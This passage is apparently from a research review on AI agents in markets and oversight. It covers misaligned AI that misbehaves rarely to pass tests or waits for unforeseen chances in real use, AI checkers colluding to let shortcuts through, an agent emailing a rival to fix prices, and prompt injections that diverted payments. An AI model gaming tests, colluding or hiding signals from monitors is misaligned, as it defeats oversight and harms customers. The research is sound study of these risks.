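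which is the chance of passing every test times the average gain from real use. This is highest when *p* = 0.9 × *N*/(*N* + 1).

| Number of tests | Chance that it behaves well each time | Chance that it passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

With more tests, the principal catches almost every misaligned AI, and any that slip through behave better in real use. If bad behaviour does little damage, the principal may even want to deploy a misaligned AI that behaves well nearly 90% of the time. But if good behaviour is worth 10 and bad behaviour does 1,000 of harm, deploying such an AI would leave the principal about 91 worse off on average. When the possible harm is catastrophic, the principal needs the tests to catch the misaligned AI.

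Tests are less likely to catch an AI system that doesn't mind behaving well. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works through an example with 1,000 tests. If the AI neither gains nor loses anything by behaving well in real use, its best plan is to misbehave about once in 1,001 occasions. This plan gives it a 37% chance of passing all the tests, though it would also rarely misbehave afterwards.

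All this depends on the AI never being certain that it is in real use. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will expose a misaligned AI that gets hints about whether it is being tested, as long as every hint it might see in real use also appears in tests with some minimum probability. This condition fails if a hint appears only in real use. A model that often suspects a test, as the most capable ones now do, doesn't necessarily break the condition, because if it has the same suspicion in real use, it has a reason to behave well there too.

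An AI could take an unforeseen option as a sign that it is in real use rather than a test. In the model, the AI faces the same choice in both, but testers can only simulate opportunities they have thought of. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's accounts and finds a password that gives it control of the company's bank. If no test included anything like that password, the agent's record of good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do next.

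### How likely and how large the loss would be

A principal who can't rule out a disastrous action may still delegate. Suppose the agent in the earlier example might have the gamble available, and otherwise has only the known action. With a half share, the principal gains 50 on average from an agent without the gamble and loses 437.5 on average from one with it, so delegating is worthwhile if the chance of the gamble is below about 10%. If the possible loss is a million instead of 1,000, the chance has to be below about one in 10,000.

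Contract theory can't supply either number, but experiments could help. Before an AI agent starts a job, its operators could list everything they think it might do, then compare the list with its logs. Repeating this with more capable models on the same jobs would show whether unlisted actions become more common or more harmful as capability grows. If those actions were harmless shortcuts, contracts would be more likely to work, because Carroll's fixed share already allows for them. Researchers could also plant a tempting and harmful option in a sealed-off test system, without telling the people who set the agent's rewards and permissions, and measure how much damage the agent did.

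A principal can learn some of what an agent is able to do by watching what it does. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) considers a principal who hires specialists more expert than herself. She may discover a new action when a specialist takes it, and if the specialist is rational, she can also infer that some options it would have preferred were unavailable. But an AI agent that was biding its time could pass over a profitable option and lead her to conclude wrongly that it didn't exist. Rare disasters are also hard to rule out. Even with an agent that never hides anything, she would need about 30,000 trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance of one in any one trial is below 1 in 10,000.

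The most useful theoretical result would be a version of Carroll's theorem in which unknown actions can do great but limited damage. It would show how much of the principal's guarantee remains as the possible loss grows, and whether an extra dollar is better spent on a larger bond, closer monitoring or tighter permissions.

Whether contracts still work probably depends on the job. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that a principal should be willing to let an AI make any decision, no matter what it is, only if the AI's values almost perfectly match the principal's own. A much looser match may be enough for a narrow task. If an AI agent can only spend up to $100 with approved sellers, and those limits hold, it can lose its principal no more than about $100, even if it finds options the principal did not foresee. Nobody can yet set a similar limit on the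 losses from an AI agent that runs code on a company's servers.

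## Do competing AI agents keep each other in check or collude?

A principal who cannot foresee what an AI agent might do could have a second AI agent compete with it or check its work. Either plan fails if the two agents do better by cooperating with each other. Economists know this problem best from sellers who keep prices high instead of undercutting each other.

Suppose two sellers meet in the same market every week. At the high price they split the customers and earn 50 each. A seller that undercuts slightly takes every customer and earns 100 that week, but its rival then drops its price to cost for good, and neither earns anything again. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of next week's profit. Keeping the high price is worth

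50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ),

which is at least 100 if δ is at least one half. The high price therefore holds if next week's profit counts for at least half of today's, even if the sellers have never spoken.

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the profit while an undercutter still takes all of it. With five sellers, δ must be at least 80%. Slow detection also makes undercutting more profitable, so if the rival in the two-seller market takes two weeks to notice, δ must be at least 71%. But charging cost from the start is also an equilibrium for two sellers, however patient they are. In theory, then, both collusive and competitive prices can last, so experiments are needed to find out which ones AI agents reach.

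### Simple learning programs

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the best-known experiment. Their sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program could charge 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the period before, so it kept a table of 225 situations by 15 prices and estimated the long-run profit for each entry. After every period it updated one entry. In the main experiment the rule was

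new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

The programs began by choosing prices at random, and gradually switched to whichever price had the highest estimate.

In the settings Calvano and colleagues tried, pairs of programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over competing firms. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both usually returned to the old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. The effect of patience was also roughly what the theory predicts. A high price in this market requires a δ of about 40%, and at 35% the programs' share of the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16%. Adding sellers also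 lowered the share, to 64% with three and 56% with four.

The programs learned very slowly, taking 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting. That is over 2,300 years if they set one price a day, or about 19 months if they set one a minute, though prices started to rise much earlier.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, so the researchers used adoption by a station's parent company to isolate the software's effect. In a 2021 version of the paper, they reported that margins rose only at stations with local competitors.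 If the software had just helped stations judge demand better, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too. In a 2020 working paper, they found that in markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. These results fit collusion well, but the researchers could not see what the software was doing.

### Language models as sellers

A language model doesn't need 850,000 periods of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in nearly the same market for 300 periods. Each copy saw prices and its own sales from up to 100 past periods and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or retaliation.

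Prices rose well above the competitive level under two versions of the prompt that differed by a few lines. The version that repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability raised prices much further and brought profits close to a monopolist's. The other version said that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. GPT-4 already had that information, so the line only changed the prompt's emphasis. Fish and colleagues also tried telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion. The average price was 1.685 with that instruction and 1.689 without it, and the agents wrote about price wars more often when they had it.

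To test whether such fears affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2. Its average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly, and its profits were 22% above the competitive level.

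In these experiments the agents could influence each other only through prices. If they can communicate in other ways, they may collude openly. In a simulated vending business described in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a competitor run by Google's Gemini 3 Pro and proposed that both charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3.00 for water. Sellers can also avoid competition without agreeing on prices. The language-model firms in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) divided several products among themselves.

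### Punishment, poor exploration and bad luck

High prices alone don't prove that sellers are punishing price cuts. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had learning programs operate batteries and found that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration. A program that rarely tries a low price may never discover that it is profitable. According to Hadfield and Koh, forcing such programs to explore pushes prices back towards the competitive level.

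Hadfield and Koh also describe work by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji on programs that trade a financial asset. Trading aggressively on good information pays on average, but random orders from other traders sometimes turn it into a loss. Suppose an aggressive order gains 32 half the time and loses 8 otherwise, for an average of 12, while a cautious order always gains 10. A program that tries each once and then picks whichever looks better has an even chance of seeing the loss first. If it does, it switches to cautious orders and never learns that aggressive ones earn more on average. A program that sees the gain first keeps placing aggressive orders, so its estimate gradually falls to the correct 12. Because only bad luck has a lasting effect, when every program learns this way, they all trade timidly and earn more at other people's expense, as a cartel would.

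*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) separated these causes by copying a running market, forcing one seller to cut its price in one copy, and comparing the rival's next price in both. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one has to drop to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut will charge 1.63 in that copy and 1.81 in the other. Even without collusion, a seller that maximizes only today's profit will lower its price by roughly a third of its rival's cut.

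In the pricing game, Q-learning programs responded to each price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, which supports Calvano and colleagues' explanation. In the trading game, the same kind of program moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour. But when one program traded more aggressively, it profited and its rival never reacted, which supports Dou and colleagues' explanation. The programs stopped trading timidly when the researchers also told them what their untried orders would have earned.

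Tran and Yu then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals and had each trained version compete with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Profit against its own copy (competition = 1) | Copy's response to a 10% price cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the model's last price | 1.50 | None | Yes |
| Often undercuts | 1.49 | Matches it in full | No, in four of nine training runs |

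The model in the first row had learned to avoid provoking a rival but not to retaliate. An authority that looked only at prices or profits could not tell the two pairs apart, though a single persistent price-cutter would break up the first. The second pair also deterred price cuts only weakly, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

Many larger models that had no such training charged high prices, probably because they were following rules of thumb about what a price should look like. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, six of seven results moved relative to the competitive and monopoly prices, although a change of currency shouldn't affect strategy. GPT-5.2 was an exception. It matched a 10% price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was 14% above the competitive level, which was not a statistically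 significant difference. Fish and colleagues' 22% comes from more and longer sessions, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The right remedy for high prices depends on their cause. If sellers punish price cuts, a regulator can make cuts harder to notice or more rewarding. If sellers have explored too little, forcing them to experiment might teach them that a cut would pay, but hiding their rivals' prices won't. Rules of thumb that keep prices high may disappear without regulation, because a seller that charges too much and can't punish anyone loses money to a cleverer rival. *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, found in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, and suggests that better algorithms may sometimes solve the problem. Better algorithms would make it worse if they were also better at punishing price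 cuts.

### Collusion under realistic conditions

Most of these experiments pit an AI agent against a copy of itself. Real competitors may differ in their software, data and time horizons. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these factors one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
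|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion. Model size was an exception, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Having four or five sellers also weakened collusion, but prices were higher with three sellers than with two, so adding sellers isn't a reliable safeguard on its own.

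How a company connects a model to the market also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest takes every customer. Standard learning programs mostly ended up pricing near cost, although one well-known type kept prices near the maximum when it faced a copy of itself. Language models that saw every past price and chose a new one each period kept prices high. Those that received summaries and only occasionally updated a plan for setting prices competed prices down almost to cost. In a related market where the goods differed, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change.

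A firm choosing its own software has some reason to prefer software that competes. Bichler and colleagues' summary-reading agents earned 71% to 72% of all profit against four standard learning programs, mostly by undercutting them. When Fish and colleagues paired agents given their two different prompts, the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more. But a company that sells AI agents to every firm in a market has a different incentive. Hadfield and Koh warn that it could offer "backdoor collusion" by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high when they meet each other. Each buyer could then profit from high prices without contacting a rival.

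Keppo and colleagues are probably right that collusion is fragile in a varied market. The petrol stations show that this is only partly reassuring, because a local market may have only two sellers and both may use similar software. GPT-5.2 is also a year old, and no comparable pricing results exist for the best models of December 2026.

### AI agents that check one another

Some proposals for safe AI depend on rivalry between AI systems. For example, one model might review another's code, or two models might debate while a person judges. As UK AISI notes, these proposals rely on the models being independent, and what independence has to mean is an open question.

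The pricing game can be adapted to this case. Suppose two AI agents check each other's work every week, and each gains 50 when one of its shortcuts gets through. An agent that reports the other's shortcut earns a reward of *r* and keeps its own 50 that week, but the other agent reports everything from then on and neither gets a shortcut through again. Staying silent pays if

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + *r*, or δ ≥ *r*/(50 + *r*).

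With a reward of 50, the agents stay silent if δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as in the market. With a reward of 450, δ has to be at least 0.9. If the two agents never meet again, any reward makes reporting worthwhile.

Repeated interaction therefore matters for checkers as it does for sellers, and the developer can reduce it by changing the pairs and erasing the agents' memories. A large reward also helps, but it gives agents a reason to make false accusations unless someone can verify them. The calculation also assumes that agents care about the reward, which is less certain after training ends.

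Shared training can also lead agents to collude. Tran and Yu trained their model only to make money from a rival that cheated, yet in some runs it enforced high prices when it met a copy of itself. Checkers that are copies of one model might likewise tolerate the same shortcuts without planning to, and adding more of them would then achieve little. If five independent checkers each overlook a fault half the time, all five miss it about 3% of the time, whereas five copies that always react alike miss it 50% of the time. Keppo and colleagues found that models of different sizes colluded almost as much as identical ones, so a smaller model is not necessarily an independent check on a larger one. However, no language model in Tran and Yu's experiments learned to punish just by training against itself, so shared training does not guarantee collusion.

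Hidden communication may be a bigger problem among AI agents that check each other's work than among agents that sell competing products. A price carries little information, but a checker has to read the other agent's work, which could contain a signal that people don't recognise. Agents that can read each other's code might not need to interact repeatedly to cooperate, as research on program equilibrium shows.

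Reading the agents' reasoning doesn't solve this. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine language models as sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate but misrepresented how it reached its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched how it reached its prices also kept them above the competitive level. Reading the reasoning can also lead to false alarms. In Tran and Yu's experiments, several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

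Other features of the pricing results do not carry over. Markets make a high price profitable for both sellers, but a checker gains from silence only if its rewards or goals make silence worthwhile. The developer sets those rewards, whereas no regulator sets the sellers' profits, so a 22% price rise is not evidence of how often a checker would stay silent. The comparison can also understate the risk. If both AI agents share a forbidden goal, they can cooperate without any threat of punishment, even in a single meeting. Experiments on sellers with opposing interests don't measure that risk. A cartel also harms its customers gradually, and authorities can break it up later, but a single act of sabotage that a checker lets through may be impossible to undo.

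### Remedies and their known effects

Several remedies are meant to make price cuts more rewarding. Keppo and colleagues mention one studied by the economists Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest, in which an online marketplace displays cheaper sellers more prominently. If this let an undercutter in the opening example keep earning 20 a week after its rival retaliates, the high price would hold only if δ were at least 62.5%, instead of 50%. The three economists studied Q-learning programs, and it is unclear how large the effect would be with language models.

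Regulators could also limit what sellers know about each other. This fits Bichler and colleagues' finding about hidden prices. Keppo and colleagues connect their results on data to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information-sharing between competitors. But they tested unequal access to data, so their drop from 22% to 7% doesn't estimate what would happen if every seller lost access. Prices are also difficult to hide from competitors, because customers need to see them and anyone can visit the shop.

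Keeping a variety of algorithms in a market looks promising in simulations, but firms would have to give up software that works well for them. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator may be able to prevent apparent collusion by making programs learn separately or by intervening while they learn. Either approach would be hard to apply to a language model that finished its training before it entered the market.

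The easiest remedy is to instruct agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that this instruction does affect GPT-5-mini's pricing. But firms profit from leaving it out, and even a sensible instruction may not have the intended effect, as Fish and colleagues found when they tried and failed to make agents less patient. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) therefore proposes that AI agents pass a certification before they make market decisions. *Institutional AI* (2026) instead proposes governing sellers through public rules that apply to the whole market. A certificate based on prices in a test market would be easy to misread, since Tran and Yu's two trained pairs would have received the same score.

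### Evidence that would settle the question

For markets, the most useful evidence would come from forcing a price cut and observing how the AI agents that firms actually use respond. Tran and Yu suggest testing the agents in a replica of their market, or comparing similar real markets if nobody can copy the agent. A large marketplace could run such a test by briefly subsidising one seller's price in randomly chosen product categories and recording how its competitors respond. If competitors cut their own prices by more than their short-run profit justified, and this made the original cut unprofitable, that would be strong evidence of punishment. The marketplace would also need to know which sellers used the same model.

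AI agents that check other agents' work need their own experiments. Researchers could plant faults in one agent's work and compare how often a copy of that agent and an agent trained by a different company report them. They could also vary whether the two agents will meet again and whether the checker knows whose work it is reading. They should first confirm that each checker can find the faults when it has no reason to hide them, since otherwise they couldn't tell a missed fault from a concealed one. If copies reported as many faults as agents from other companies did, and the prospect of another meeting made no difference, developers could rely on checkers with more confidence. If reports fell only when the agents expected to meet again, changing the pairs would be an easy remedy. If copies failed to report faults even when they didn't expect to meet again, developers would need checkers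 with different training.

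## Do markets run by AI agents serve the people they represent?

Collusion hurts buyers by keeping prices high. Even in a competitive market, a person can get a bad deal because their AI agent searched or bargained badly. But an experiment suggests that a well-run market can make up for very poor traders.

### Random traders and language models

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) replaced human traders with programs that named prices at random. The programs traded in a double auction, the format of most large stock exchanges, in which buyers raise their bids, sellers lower their asking prices, and a trade happens as soon as the two meet. Each market had 12 traders, and the programs drew prices between 1 and 200 (Ladley, 2012, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*). Some programs could name any price in that range, while others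 were limited to prices at which they would not lose money.

Economists judge such a market by its efficiency, the total gain from its trades as a share of the largest possible gain. Suppose two buyers value a bicycle at $90 and $60, and two sellers will accept no less than $50 and $80. If the $90 buyer trades with the $50 seller, they gain $40 between them and nobody else can trade profitably. If the $90 buyer instead trades with the $80 seller, and the $60 buyer with the $50 seller, the two trades gain only $20 in total, so the market is 50% efficient. The price doesn't affect efficiency, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays.

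The random programs that could not trade at a loss reached about 99% efficiency, about the same as business students in the same market. Programs that could trade at a loss reached no more than about 90%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure rather than from the traders' intelligence or motives.

This slightly overstates the role of the rules. The operator of a real marketplace doesn't know what a bicycle is worth to each buyer, so it can't stop anyone from overpaying. Avoiding losses is a basic skill that somebody has to build into the trader. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the experiment and found that the result also depends crucially on a subtle assumption about the trading protocol. And an efficient market can still leave one person with very little of the gain.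 If the $90 buyer pays $89 for the $50 seller's bicycle, the market is 100% efficient, but the buyer gains only $1.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put language models into a double auction that the economist Vernon Smith had run with people in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. In each round of ideal trading, six pairs would trade at around $2.00 and gain $7.50 in total.

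| Traders | Efficiency in round 1 | Efficiency in round 5 | Typical distance from the $2.00 price in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79% | 91% | 11.7% |
| Smith's human traders | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

The models lost out mainly by failing to trade, and rarely by making foolish trades. Most of them improved their offers by one cent at a time, and GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap between bid and asking price had almost closed. A round ended after 300 turns. Closing a $1 gap in one-cent steps takes 100 turns, so there was time to close at most three such gaps, although six pairs could have traded. In GPT-5.4's worst round, the market produced only 36% of the possible gain. Gode and Sunder's random programs could not hold out for a better price, which probably helped them.

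Longer rounds might have produced more trades, and the instructions told the models to maximise profit without mentioning the risk of not trading. But *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024) also found that earlier models did not settle on the competitive price. Market rules that work well for people, or even for programs that trade at random, may not suit language models.

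Other rules might suit AI agents better, such as a single round of bids, which leaves no room for endless haggling. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) simulates auctions in which AI agents bid for the right to handle a user's request, and finds that simple first-price auctions often lose little of the available value. However, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that current technical standards let an AI agent reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but don't settle who gets the resource when many agents want it. Tomašev and colleagues' auctions with equal budgets are one proposal for filling that gap.

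### Shopping in Microsoft's simulated market

In a double auction, every unit is the same, but most shoppers also have to find out what is for sale and whether it suits them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led project, simulated this with AI agents on both sides. Each customer wanted one to three dishes from a Mexican restaurant, plus one or two amenities such as live music or parking. The customer's agent had to search for restaurants, question their agents, receive offers and pay for one. A second version used building contractors instead of restaurants. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

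The researchers measured a customer's gain as

value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order includes every dish and amenity the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 at a suitable restaurant gains $22. One who pays $15 at a restaurant without the live music they wanted loses $15. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains over all customers.

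With an ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without knowing its amenities. When the search always returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. The second result is good evidence that the agents could question businesses and compare a few offers, but weaker evidence that they could shop on their own, because the search had already done the hardest part, finding the best matches.

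Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that unsuitable businesses filled the agents' working memory with irrelevant text and often made their offers first.

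The agents strongly favored the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third, which the researchers describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors, but even then the first offer was 4.5 times as likely to win as the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by answering faster than by improving its food or cutting its prices. A marketplace could remove much of this advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together.

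The researchers also let some businesses cheat by filling their descriptions with invented awards, fake customer numbers, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injections. Prompt injections are passages written to look like instructions to the AI agent that reads them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tricks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though a strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injections often diverted every payment to the cheating business.

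Newer models may do better, and so may GPT-5 with more than the minimal reasoning the researchers used. The welfare measure is also harsh, because most people would get some pleasure from a good meal without live music. No agent in the simulation learned from experience, so cheats didn't lose their reputation, but they didn't refine their tricks either. People who can keep trying are harder to resist. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran a shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

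### Stronger and weaker bargainers

In Microsoft's market, an agent's mistakes mostly hurt its own customer, but when two AI agents haggle, one person's loss can be another's gain. Anthropic's Project Deal, run in December 2025 and published in April 2026, is the best evidence on this so far because its agents traded real people's belongings. In the market where deals were carried out, the 69 participants' agents made 186 of them, worth just over $4,000.

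At the same time, Anthropic ran three more copies of the market with the same people and belongings. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare the prices different models got for the same item.

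On average, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more for an item than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Both differences are sizeable relative to the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. A missed deal can leave both people worse off, whereas a lower price only moves money from seller to buyer.

If everyone switched to Opus, nobody would have a bargaining advantage. Each person would still have a reason to pay for a stronger model than everyone else's, and the spending could leave them no better off against each other.

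People barely noticed which model they had. They rated the fairness of both models' deals almost identically, and their satisfaction differed too little to rule out chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, which could also be chance. The average fairness scores don't show that individual deals were fair, because the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so two deals that were unfair in opposite directions could average out as fair.

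The participants were volunteers from one company who had good reasons to be nice to each other. Stronger agents may also have picked better opportunities, in which case Anthropic's estimates of the effect on price would be too high. The largest gap in the experiment is that nobody traded for themselves, so it can show that Opus served people better than Haiku, but not that either did better than its owner would have. The closest evidence on that comparison is that 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

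Other research also finds that differences in agents' abilities lead to unequal deals. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites experiments by Zhu, Sun and colleagues in which AI agents differed greatly in bargaining ability and sometimes overspent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies: offering everyone a basic agent, and certifying agents' abilities so that each deals only with its equals. It also argues that AI agents could reduce the power that online platforms have over their users.

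### When many agents make the same mistake

One bad bargain has little effect on the rest of a market, but thousands of AI agents making the same mistake can move prices. Suppose 100 agents estimate the value of a bicycle, and each is typically off by $10. If their errors are independent, the high and low guesses partly cancel, and the average is typically off by only $1. If the agents are copies of one model and all make the same error, the average is still typically off by $10.

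Most real cases lie somewhere between. With *N* agents, the typical error of the average is

$10 × √((1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*),

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.20 | $1.00 | $0.01 |
| 0.4 | $6.80 | $6.40 | $6.30 |
| 0.7 | $8.50 | $8.40 | $8.40 |
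| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

With even a moderate correlation, adding more agents soon stops helping.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation in a prediction market, where traders buy shares that pay out if a given answer is right. Ten copies of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model had a correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market got 67.6% of questions right, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Markets with 5 to 40 copies did about equally well. Using models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40.

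Part of the cause was training on human preferences, which pushes a model towards answers people like. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a developer who left it out would lose accuracy. Most of the models tested were small, and the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, where models may be especially likely to get the same questions wrong.

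Using several companies' models may help less than Begin and colleagues' result suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But some of that correlation would exist between any forecasters. If two people independently give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors match perfectly, because both errors depend only on how the coin lands. Similarly, Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than expected by chance, even if neither influences the other.

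Shopping agents also tend to agree. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) reports research by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which 73% of the products chosen by one agent were also chosen by at least one other. Sometimes this may be because they all found the best product. Shoppers also have good reason to choose the same few agents. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Gemini and Muse scored highest in Visa's trial, and Muse alone already places about half of the agent orders that Forter counts. If shoppers keep moving to the most accurate agent, each may get better advice while the market as a whole becomes more exposed to that agent's mistakes.

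Mistakes that AI agents share don't always hurt consumers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which the agents' distorted choices push prices down, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes.

### What investigators found after the Flash Crash

Trading programs can also fail together without being copies of each other, as they did on 6 May 2010. Two US regulators released their staff's findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). An investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

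High trading volume often means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when people rush to sell. If a panic doubles trading from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, a program that sells 9% of volume doubles its own sales from 900 to 1,800 a minute, just when the market is least able to absorb them.

*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the regulators' commissioners, stressed that the program was not the only cause. Economic news from Europe had already unsettled the markets, and sellers were struggling to find buyers before the big sale began. Traders then spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the investigators' conclusion that selling programs and other trading algorithms can together make buyers and sellers scarce very quickly. It also notes that many firms had their own rules for pausing trading. A pause protects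 the firm that makes it, but when many firms pause at once, few buyers are left.

The Flash Crash is only a partial example of correlated error, because the firms used different programs that reacted to the same signals. A variety of AI models would not prevent that shared reaction. But if a million AI agents run on one model, a single misleading news story could lead all of them to sell. Traders in 2010 didn't have this second problem, and a variety of models might prevent it.

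### Stand-ins that search widely but match badly

AI agents can also share a weakness unrelated to trading, in that they know their owners imperfectly. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, asks when this cancels out the benefit of easier search. Her main example is dating, where people can either meet a few candidates in person or let AI stand-ins trained on their data meet everyone else's stand-ins and pick the best match.

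In the simplest version, people differ in one trait. The person searching is at 0, everyone else is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a smaller distance means a better match. The best of *m* people met at random is 1/(*m* + 1) away on average, so the average distance is 0.33 after two meetings and 0.10 after nine. An AI stand-in's position equals the real person's position plus a random error. Even with unlimited candidates, the platform can only find a stand-in at 0, and the person it represents may be some distance away.

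| Typical error of each stand-in | Average distance with unlimited AI search | Meetings needed to do better in person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 0.113 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.225 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 2 |

Liang proves that some finite number of meetings always beats unlimited AI search. Two meetings suffice if people differ in enough traits. Close matches are then extremely rare, so a stand-in that looks close usually does so only because of chance errors.

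However, meeting two people in person may be only slightly better than using the platform. With 50 traits and the largest error in the table, the average distance is 0.971 for the better of two people met in person and 0.980 for both the platform's choice and one person met at random, so the platform is nearly useless in this case. In the model, people must also accept whomever the platform picks. In practice, they could let AI stand-ins draw up a shortlist and then meet the people on it, which would combine wide search with better judgement.

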